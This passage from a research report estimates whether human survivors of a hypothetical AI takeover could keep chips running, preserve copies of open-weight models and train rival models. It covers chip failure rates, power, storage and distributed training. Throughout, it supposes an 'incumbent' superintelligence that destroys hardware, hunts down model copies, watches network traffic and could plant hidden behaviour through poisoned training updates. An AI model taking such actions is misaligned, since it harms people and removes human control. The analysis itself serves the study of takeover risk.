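Much of the evidence comes from large training runs, in which thousands of chips work in step and one fault can stop them all. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this to one failure per 50,000 hours of chip time, or about one per chip every six years. Counting only the 268 interruptions that involved the chips themselves, Epoch AI gets one per chip every nine years. If each of those had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 11 percent of its chips a year.

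But many failures leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026) cites data showing that restarting the program on the same machines fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. Ten came with an error code from a chip. Nvidia's recommended response was to restart the program for two of those, reset the chip for six, and reboot the server for two.

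*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed breakdown, listing the causes of interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. The table's last column is an inference about what people without suppliers could do.

| Cause | Share of interruptions | Remedy without suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor | 22.9% | Restart or reset. If the fault persists, discard the whole chip |
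| Devices on the server's internal connections, including some drives and AI chips | 18.0% | Swap the device for one from another server |
| The processor itself and its built-in memory | 8.6% | Reset. If the fault persists, discard the chip |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% | Swap |
| Storage drives | 4.4% | Swap |
| Server cooling | 0.3% | Repair or swap a fan or pump |
| Software, maintenance, reboots and communication timeouts | 33.7% | Restart |

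The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and 31.6 percent of them came from the chip, its memory or its heat sensors. If a server holds eight chips, and every such fault had been fatal, the share of chips lost each year would be

0.316 × 2.3 × 365 / 8,000 ≈ 3.3 percent.

This could be too high, since a reset fixes some of these faults. It could also be too low, because Meta removes misbehaving chips early and some of the faults in the second row involved chips too. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of those failures needed a repair by the manufacturer. Survivors couldn't send anything back, and if they could repair none of it themselves, they would lose 21 to 46 percent of their hardware in a year.

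The weak point also varies between chips. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days and found that memory errors were more than 30 times rarer than errors in the rest of the chip. Most of their findings concern models older than the H100. The H100 has more memory and, by one count cited in *Leto*, 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as an A100. The least reliable component in the Illinois study was a small helper processor that usually recovered after a reboot. But someone has to notice a fault before they can fix it, and one memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring the chip closely enough to reset it.

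Small groups would have fewer interruptions because they would use fewer chips. If each chip failed on average once every 50,000 hours, a cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about every two days and a cluster of 16 about every four months. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a group would lose little work to an interruption as long as it could get the machine running again.

### The longest record

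Tom's Hardware popularised a claim that data-centre chips last only one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to a pseudonymous investor who posted an extract from what was probably a paid interview with an unnamed Google engineer. Google has said publicly that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server, though Goedecke admits that Amazon might have been replacing dead chips from a stockpile.

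The best long-term evidence is from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 Nvidia processors from 2012 to 2019. Failures were rare until 2015, then rose to an average of 12 processors a day, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. Oak Ridge's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the fault to a corroding resistor on the cards that held the silicon chips. The chips themselves were sound. Technicians couldn't easily repair the resistor, and Nvidia had stopped making the cards, but the laboratory eventually obtained about 9,500 replacements.

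Zimmer and colleagues assumed that, after the replacements, one of the 9,500 newer processors and five of the 9,188 older ones failed each day. That is about 4 percent a year for the newer group and 20 percent for the older. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a loss of 30 percent a year, also based on Titan. Heat accounts for much of the variation. Goedecke looked only at the processors nearest the cold air and found that over 95 percent survived three years. Among these, over 90 percent in the coolest positions and over 60 percent in the warmest still worked after six years, or losses of about 2 and 8 percent a year.

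Titan shows the risk of relying on a single type of chip. Thousands of its cards had the same cheap, faulty part, which began to fail at about the same time in all of them. A group whose 16 chips came from one production batch could go a long time without trouble, then lose most of them within a year or two. But the laboratory also found that failures were strongly related to heat and use, so chips that a group ran cool, or kept switched off in a dry place, might last considerably longer than Titan's.

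### What would be left of 1,000 chips

If a group starts with 1,000 chips, loses a fixed share *f* of them each year and can't replace any, it has 1,000 × (1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup> left after *t* years. The first three rows of the table use this rule. The last two instead assume that chips wear out around an average age, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Epoch AI uses this assumption to estimate the world's stock of Nvidia chips, with an average lifespan of 5 years as its default and 9 years as one of the alternatives.

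| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% lost each year | 774 | 599 | 358 |
| 10% lost each year | 590 | 349 | 122 |
| 20% lost each year, like Titan's older processors | 328 | 107 | 12 |
| Average lifespan of 9 years | 996 | 252 | 0 |
| Average lifespan of 5 years | 500 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |

The choice between the two kinds of rule makes little difference when counting today's chips, because most of them are new. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2025 was 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at the default lifespan and 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> at a lifespan of 3 years. Over 20 years, one rule leaves a few hundred working chips and the other leaves none. Epoch AI chose 5 years as a midpoint between the failure rates of Titan and of Meta's Llama run, not by counting dead chips. It noted that real lifespans are probably longer because some of those failures weren't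 permanent.

Chip failures also limit the total computing a group can ever do. At a loss of 10 percent a year, 1,000 H100s would deliver about 9,500 chip-years before the last one failed. At 40 percent of top speed, that is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, six times the training compute of GPT-4 but only a quarter of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used earlier as an example of a large run today. Sixteen chips would deliver about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Survivors who wanted to train something bigger would need better methods.

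A lack of spare parts is less of a problem for a group with many chips. A thousand chips come in about 125 servers, and servers with dead chips can supply fans, power supplies, drives and cables to the rest. A group with two servers has far fewer parts to reuse, and one broken circuit board could disable eight of its sixteen chips. Cables are its smallest problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of Alibaba's links between servers and network switches fail each month. At that rate, a group with a few dozen cables would lose one every few years.

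### Powering 1, 16 or 1,000 chips

The equipment around an H100 roughly doubles the power needed to run it. The extra power goes to ordinary processors, storage, network switches, cooling and electrical losses, the categories Epoch AI uses to break down a data centre's power use. The table applies that doubling to all three groups. Its figures are based on a diesel generator that burns 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour and a 400-watt solar panel that averages 15 percent of its rated output.

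| H100s | Power with cooling | Diesel for a year | Solar panels for the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | 3,700 litres | 23 |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 59,000 litres | 370 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 3.7 million litres | 23,000 |

A portable generator could run one chip, a farm's standby generator could run 16, and a large hospital backup generator could run 1,000. Fuel would be the difficulty, because untreated diesel degrades after about a year and running even 16 chips would burn two road tankers of it annually.

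Solar power is more practical over decades, since panels usually work for 25 years or more, longer than most of the chips would last. One chip needs about as many panels as fit on the roof of a large house, and 16 need enough to cover a big barn's roof. A thousand chips would need nearly five hectares of panels, or a small hydroelectric station. Batteries and inverters wear out sooner than panels. A group could do without most of its batteries by computing only in daylight and saving its progress each evening, but it would lose more than half its computing time.

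So for a small group, electricity is a manageable problem, and the chips would probably fail before the means of powering them did.

### Why new chips are so hard to make

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes chip manufacturing as one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed. A handful of factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make virtually all advanced AI chips. They print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. The factories also depend on thousands of specialised inputs, including silicon wafers, ultrapure gases and light-sensitive chemicals, and many of these have only a few suppliers.

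Written instructions wouldn't be enough to restart chip production. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. The group uses this to argue against a sudden massacre, because an AI that killed the people who run the power grid and the chip factories would lose its supply of replacement chips unless it had already learned to do their jobs. A commenter objected that the argument overlooks obvious ways an AI might get around these difficulties. Either way, an incumbent AI that planned to last would want working chip factories of its own, and survivors might find it easier to steal chips from those factories than to build one themselves.

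Even a huge industrial economy like China's has found it hard to replace foreign suppliers. Its leading AI chip designer, Huawei, relied on TSMC for processors and on imported high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its export controls. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei's output in 2025 was about 800,000 AI chips, and suggests that the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may include only chips made entirely within China.

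New chip factories take years to build even when every supplier is available. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. New chipmaking processes take far longer to develop, often decades, according to Barnett. Researchers were experimenting with extreme ultraviolet printing in the 1980s, and the first phones with chips made that way went on sale in 2019.

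### Older factories and hand-made chips

Survivors might do better to aim for an older kind of chip. Factories in the early 2010s could make what the industry calls 28-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet light. Titan's processors were of this generation, and each could do 1.31 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about 750 times as many, but part of that gap exists because the figure for Titan's processors is for much more precise arithmetic.

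An old factory could make faster chips with a modern design. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, was also a 28-nanometre product and did 9.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> simple operations a second. An H100 does about 21 times as many of the same kind, and its practical advantage is larger because Google's chip could only run finished models and had very slow memory. Still, a group with a working 28-nanometre factory could build a useful AI computer from several hundred or several thousand chips. But the factory would also need pure chemicals, precision machines and a steady supply of parts, each of which depends on its own industry.

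Hand-made chips are far too weak for building a rival AI. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, used second-hand equipment to make a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. It was comparable to commercial chips from the early 1970s. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, nearly 70 million times as many, and each switches much faster.

### If industry had to start again

How long a full recovery would take depends on how much the takeover destroyed, and research on the collapse of civilisation offers no firm estimate. In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, who studies global catastrophes, considered disasters that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people. She thought each was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, partly because leftover supplies would give the survivors time to relearn basic skills. Making chips would be much harder than surviving in this way.

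The philosopher Karim Jebari argues that farming would probably begin again, because it began independently in several parts of the world. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, so it is hard to judge whether a second one would take a century or several thousand years. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* (2014) is a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch, points out that people have already used up much of the easily reached coal and oil. He thinks charcoal, water and wind could replace some of it, but that industrialising again would be much harder without fossil fuels.

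None of this work estimates how long it would take to make advanced chips again, or assumes an opponent trying to prevent this. The only precedent is the original development. Engineers took 64 years to get from the first integrated circuit in 1958 to the H100 in 2022, with a growing world economy to pay for it. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge of what works, but far fewer people. Even if they took half as long, a stock of 1,000 old chips losing 10 percent a year would shrink to 34 before the first new ones arrived. The incumbent would also have those 32 years to notice an industry that needs mines, chemical works and factories that use as much power as a small city.

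## Would copies of open models survive, and what would it take to run them?

Anyone with a spare drive can make an exact copy of a model's weights, whereas nobody can make an H100 at home. The best open-weight models of 2026 fit on one consumer drive, so some copies would probably survive a takeover. Running the largest ones takes a big server, though not necessarily one with AI chips. A gaming graphics card can run smaller models, which in 2025 were 6 to 12 months behind the best.

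### The size of the files

Barnett puts the weights of a top open model at around 1 terabyte, and the newest models are somewhat larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot has already compressed the model a lot. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the company's newer model in the same size class. Either model would fit on a 2-terabyte solid-state drive the size of a stick of chewing gum.

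A small model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which would fit on a DVD. The programs needed to run a model are also small, but a group must have copies of them too, including the drivers for its particular hardware.

### What download counts measure

Most developers of open models publish them on Hugging Face, a website that counts downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and found that total downloads had reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Very large models are also downloaded often. In spring 2026, the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, which has 1.1 trillion weights, listed 5.35 million downloads.

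There must be far fewer than 5.35 million complete copies of that model. At 4 bits per weight, that many copies would fill about 3 million terabytes, and very few people own a computer that could run even one. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site usually counts requests for a small settings file, not for the weights. A program that only checks whether the settings have changed adds one to the count. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that the figures also include repeat downloads by the same user. Lambert and Brand say that automated tests and bots inflate the numbers further, particularly for small models.

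Other errors make the counts too low. A company may download a model once and copy it to thousands of its own machines. People also get models from other websites, such as ModelScope in China, or from each other.

About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. So there are probably millions of copies of small models, many on home computers, and far fewer copies of the largest models. If one in a thousand Kimi K2.5 downloads left a complete copy that somebody kept, there would be about 5,000 copies. That fraction is a guess, though Barnett also writes of thousands of people downloading a public release. Many of the copies would be in the data centres of companies that sell access to the model, where an incumbent would look first.

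An incumbent that tried to delete 5,000 copies of a model and missed one in a thousand would leave five. Those five would be as useful as the original 5,000, because any group that found one could make more. Chips can't be copied this way, so five surviving chips would be of little use to anyone.

### How long a copy lasts

A drive in storage gradually becomes less reliable. The figures in the table are rough because they come from manufacturers' ratings and general experience with old media, and because individual drives and discs vary a lot.

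| Medium | Likely life without power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 5 to 20 years | The magnetic pattern lasts, but the motor or reading heads may fail |
| Solid-state drive | 1 year if worn out and warm, several years if new and cool | Stores data as electric charge, which leaks away |
| Magnetic tape | Up to 30 years in a cool, dry room | Needs a matching tape drive, which few people own |
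| Recordable optical disc | 10 to 50 years, and longer for special archival discs | Kimi K3 would take up sixteen 100-gigabyte discs |

Solid-state drives are the most common choice for large models because they are fast, but they are the worst for long-term storage. The industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated writing life to keep its data for a year without power at 30 °C. Every extra 5 °C roughly halves that time. A drive filled once and stored in a cool cellar should keep its data much longer.

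A group can check whether a file has changed by using a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. If even one bit of the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes. Developers split large models into many files, so a group with two damaged copies can take the good files from each. The group can also store repair data that lets a program rebuild missing pieces. If it has checksums from before the takeover, it can also tell whether the incumbent tampered with a file.

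Regular checking makes an enormous difference. Suppose a group has three copies, and each has a 5 percent chance of becoming unreadable in any year, independently of the others. If nobody touches them for 20 years, the chance of losing all three is

(1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 26 percent.

If the group checks them every year and replaces any bad copy from a good one, it loses the model only when all three fail in the same year. Over 20 years, the chance of that is about

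20 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.25 percent.

The group would need about three replacement drives in that time, which it could take from abandoned computers for the first decade or two. Drive failures are not really independent, since one fire can destroy every drive in a house, so keeping a copy somewhere else would be safer. Even so, the group could preserve a model for much longer than it could keep its chips running.

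### Nobody can verify that every copy is gone

Barnett considers the same problem for governments that want to ban a dangerous model. A government that had deleted such a model might be unable to prove this to its rivals. Ordinary training leaves many copies, because developers load the weights onto many chips at once and save the model repeatedly. Even if the records of the training run were tamper-proof, somebody might have extracted the weights by measuring the hardware's power use or other physical behaviour. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and thinks public release makes a model even harder to contain.

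An incumbent AI would have some advantages over a government in eliminating copies. It would only have to convince itself that they were gone, and it could search buildings without anyone's permission. It might also have records of who downloaded which models, since Hugging Face can produce logs of individual requests. But those logs would not show a copy passed to a friend on a portable drive. A switched-off drive gives off no signal, and its owner may have forgotten what is on it. So the incumbent could greatly reduce the number of copies but would have trouble confirming that none remained.

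### The memory needed to run a model

The memory a computer needs to run a model at a useful speed is

number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory.

People often round the two-byte (16-bit) weights of a finished model to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Nvidia's *GPU Memory Essentials for AI Performance* says this keeps most of a model's accuracy. The loss is usually smaller at 8 bits than at 4. The same guide suggests allowing twice as much memory as the weights take up, to leave room for everything else, which gives 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits. But part of that allowance is for optimizer states, extra numbers that a program keeps for each weight during training, so a group that only wanted to run the model would need less.

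Working memory mostly holds the model's record of the text it has processed so far, so it grows with the length of the text. For a model with a trillion weights, a tenth of the size of the weights is a reasonable allowance:

8 bits: 10<sup>12</sup> × 1 byte + 10 percent = 1,100 gigabytes

4 bits: 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes + 10 percent = 550 gigabytes

Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 8-bit version needs 14 of them and the 4-bit version needs 7. The 4-bit version therefore fits on a standard server, which has eight. Kimi K3 needs 20 H100s for its weights alone. A group with 16 would have to compress it further or put part of it in its servers' ordinary memory.

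A model with 30 billion weights takes 30 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, too much for the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090 gaming card. At 4 bits it takes 15 gigabytes, leaving 9 for working memory and other programs. A typical model of this size uses about a quarter of a megabyte of working memory for each token of text, so 8 gigabytes would be enough for around 32,000 tokens. That is roughly 24,000 words, the length of a long conversation or a fairly large program.

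### Why ordinary memory can be enough

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 896 groups of weights, called experts, in its main layers. For each token, the model selects 16 of them, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights.

This matters because a computer has to read all the weights that take part before it can produce the next token. At 4 bits per weight, K3 requires 52 gigabytes of reading per token. A large server with ordinary memory chips can read about 460 gigabytes per second, so its top speed would be

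460 / 52 ≈ 9 tokens per second.

The server might run at half its theoretical speed, but 4 or 5 tokens per second is still close to people's reading speed. If every weight were used for each token, the server would have to read 1,400 gigabytes per token and would produce one token every three seconds.

The server needs enough memory to hold the whole model, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. Two terabytes would be enough, and many businesses own servers of that size for their databases. Estimates of the world's AI chips don't include these machines. If an incumbent destroyed every AI chip but left ordinary servers alone, people could therefore still run one of the best open models, at least slowly.

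A desktop PC could even run K3 by reading its experts from the drive as needed. If the drive read 7 gigabytes per second, K3 would produce a token about every seven seconds, or 12,000 tokens (about 9,000 words) a day. That is slow, but a patient group could still ask it a few important questions.

Low speed hampers research more than conversation. A reasoning model may write 50,000 tokens before it answers a hard question, which would take almost three hours at 5 tokens per second. AI chips produce much more in total when they handle many requests together, but an ordinary processor does arithmetic too slowly to gain much from this. A group with a database server would have one slow assistant, or a few, while a company has thousands.

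### How far open models trail the best

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, the RTX 5090, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 31 billion weights, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on an index that combines several tests. OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of December 2024, scored 52.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, for example, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion weights, scored 57.5 percent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 31 percent for the original GPT-4. But people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated Phi-4 slightly below GPT-4, which was a year and a half older. Their votes are also an imperfect measure, because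 they depend on style as well as substance.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures for open models of any size, comparing scores on a single index on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before that date, and the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases and shrinks at each one. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when the weights came out in November.

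The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI puts the average gap for early 2026 at 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in computer security. The best open model for that work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is still very capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

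These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An incumbent might well be an unreleased model, and the best stored model would then be more than three months behind it on the day of the takeover.

### What a stored model lacks

A stored model contains no information about events after its training data ends. It could explain how a power grid works, but not which parts of the local grid still work or what the incumbent has built since. Survivors would have to find these things out themselves, and could then type them in. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, the equivalent of several long novels.

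The model also doesn't retain what it learns from one session to the next, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. The group can save notes and load them in later sessions, which works well for facts and instructions but less well for skills that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. An engineer who repaired the same servers for ten years would get much better at it, but the model would only have more notes to work from. To change the weights, the group would need to train the model further, which takes more hardware than running it.

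The developers' own limits are harder to overcome. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models could handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Building a rival AI would take a great many such tasks. A model can sometimes do better with more time, for instance by writing fifty versions of a program and keeping the one that passes every test. That helps much less with AI research, where a single test can take a small group weeks.

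## What could a group train on small or scattered hardware?

A group that wanted more than its stored model could offer would have to train. With 16 H100s, it could improve an existing model in weeks or months, but training a respectable new one would take years. With 1,500 H100s, it could train something like the best open model of early 2025 from scratch in under three months. Neither group could repeat today's largest training runs before its chips wore out.

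### How long a training run takes

The time needed for a run is

time = required FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of top speed achieved).

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the institute where Soares works, gives a figure to check this against. It says that 16 H100s would need 730 days for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limits on cluster size and training in a treaty that the institute has proposed. An H100's top speed is 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so at full use

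10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 1) = 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 731 days.

The published figure therefore matches chips that always run at top speed. At a more typical 40 percent of that speed, the same run takes five years. The published figure also matches chips running at half of top speed in a less precise 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast.

In the table, each H100 runs at 40 percent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The gaming card runs at 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the speed *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured on an RTX 3090. The 1,500 chips are those that would remain if an incumbent missed one in 10,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents counted in January 2026.

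| Hardware | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (a very large run today) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 11 years | 1,100 years | 4,200 years | 530,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 20 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,500 H100s | 5 hours | 19 days | 77 days | 26 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 28 hours | 145 days |

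Chip failures would keep the 26-year run from ever finishing. If 10 percent of the 1,500 chips failed each year, they would complete only about a third of it, and even at 5 percent a year they would fall short. With 10 percent failing each year, 16 chips would take seven years instead of five to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and could never reach 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

In September 2026, the open research project Marin began a public training run for a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model uses 23 billion weights for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. At six FLOP per active weight per token, the run needs 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which 1,500 H100s could do in about seven weeks.

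All of these times assume that the chips are in one place, with fast links and enough memory. Survivors might have neither.

### Training in several places at once

Exchanging updates after every step, as ordinary training does, is far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion weights and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs around 235,000 of them, so training would take about 5,000 years.

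Distributed training gets round this by exchanging updates much less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site has its own chips and a complete copy of the model. All the sites start a round with the same weights, θ<sub>old</sub>. Each then trains alone on its own data for perhaps 30 to 500 steps, ending with weights θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> and so on up to θ<sub>M</sub> for *M* sites. The sites share how far their weights have moved and take the average:

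Δ = [(θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>M</sub>)] / *M*

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − αΔ

If α is 1, this averages the models. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives much better results. Every site then loads θ<sub>new</sub> and starts again. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data than if they exchanged it after every step, and the model is only slightly worse.

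Sites can also compress what they send. A team led by the company Covenant AI used a method that divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

(4,096 × 32 bits) / (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146 times less data.

The site records everything it didn't send and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes in the same direction build up until the site sends them.

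Spreading a training run across sites wastes some computation. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as many FLOP as one data centre to produce the same model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) draws on the same follow-up study but is more optimistic, emphasising that the method does better as models grow and in some settings beats ordinary training. By either account, a run split across a handful of sites would lose little.

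Survivors' sites would be unreliable and have mismatched equipment, which early versions of DiLoCo handled badly because every site had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes the waiting. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and lets a site that drops out rejoin later. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on two generations of Google chip. The slowest sites were 18 percent behind the fastest even before the researchers added random delays, but no site sat idle, and the model scored about as well as one trained by a system that waited for every site. The method also matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights.

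Companies with good private links can go further. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it reached in a single data centre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a model with 12 billion weights that Google trained across four regions of the United States. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is slow for a data centre but 30 to 80 times the home upload speed above.

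### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run so far to use ordinary internet connections. It also reports how models from the main earlier runs scored on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would score 25 percent. The FLOP figures come from the six-FLOP rule.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Sites at one time | Exam score |
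|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | – | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 17 on average | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 (Meta, in a data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 | 65.6% |

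Covenant-72B matched a model that Meta had trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. But Meta released that model in July 2023, so it was a very weak standard by 2026. Consilience did no better than chance, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run mainly as proof that such training was possible.

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, with an average of 17 sites training at a time. Each site needed a server with at least eight B200s, so the run used an average of at least 135 chips at once, or about 340 H100-equivalents. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so communication took only about 5 percent of the run. But each site processed just 12 million tokens per round, which means its B200s ran at about a fifth of their top speed. If scattered survivors did no better, the times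 in the first table would double.

Training runs over the internet still use far less compute than those of the leading developers. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the biggest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B's 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is also about a thousandth of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The compute used in internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall, but Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade because nobody was likely to pool enough chips. The next model from Covenant-72B's network was smaller, with 10 billion weights. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day contest in the summer of 2026 in which people took turns to improve it.

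DiLoCo doesn't help people whose machines can't hold the whole model. They can instead split the model, so that each machine stores a few layers and passes its results to the next. Larger models suit this better, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data to pass on. The company Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on volunteers' machines, shrinking the data passed between layers up to 100-fold. This is probably the most that owners of gaming cards could hope to copy, and the machines must stay in constant contact.

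### Training under an incumbent's nose

The participants in these experiments had working internet access, and nobody powerful was trying to stop them. Covenant-72B's participants coordinated through a public blockchain and a commercial storage company. Barnett, writing about governments, suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, although skilled opponents might disguise them. An incumbent that ran the network itself could detect these patterns much more easily. Twenty sites that each upload a large file every 21 minutes for about 80 days, roughly the length of the Covenant-72B run, would be easy to notice.

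A superintelligence could also join the training run. Anyone could contribute to training Covenant-72B, so its organisers had to detect useless or dishonest contributions. Their program tested some of the updates each round to see whether they reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text, and it scaled down unusually large ones so that no participant could dominate. This was enough to deal with people who wanted payment without doing the work. But a superintelligence might be able to write updates that pass such a test and still ruin the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Survivors would have to restrict the run to people they trusted, which would leave them with fewer chips.

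The group could avoid the network by sending couriers with drives. If the sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, a run of 100,000 steps would need only 200 exchanges. But at Covenant-72B's pace, 500 steps take less than six hours, so the sites would have to either sit idle while the couriers travelled or train separately for far longer than the DiLoCo researchers tested. Moving all the chips into one building is simpler, if the group can do it once without being noticed.

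### One chip with a lot of ordinary memory

Training needs much more memory than running a model. For each weight, a standard program stores the weight itself (2 bytes), the change it is about to make (2 bytes), and two running averages that decide the size of the change (8 bytes). A model with 70 billion weights therefore takes up

70 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 12 bytes = 840 gigabytes,

which is more than ten H100s can hold, before counting the intermediate results for each example.

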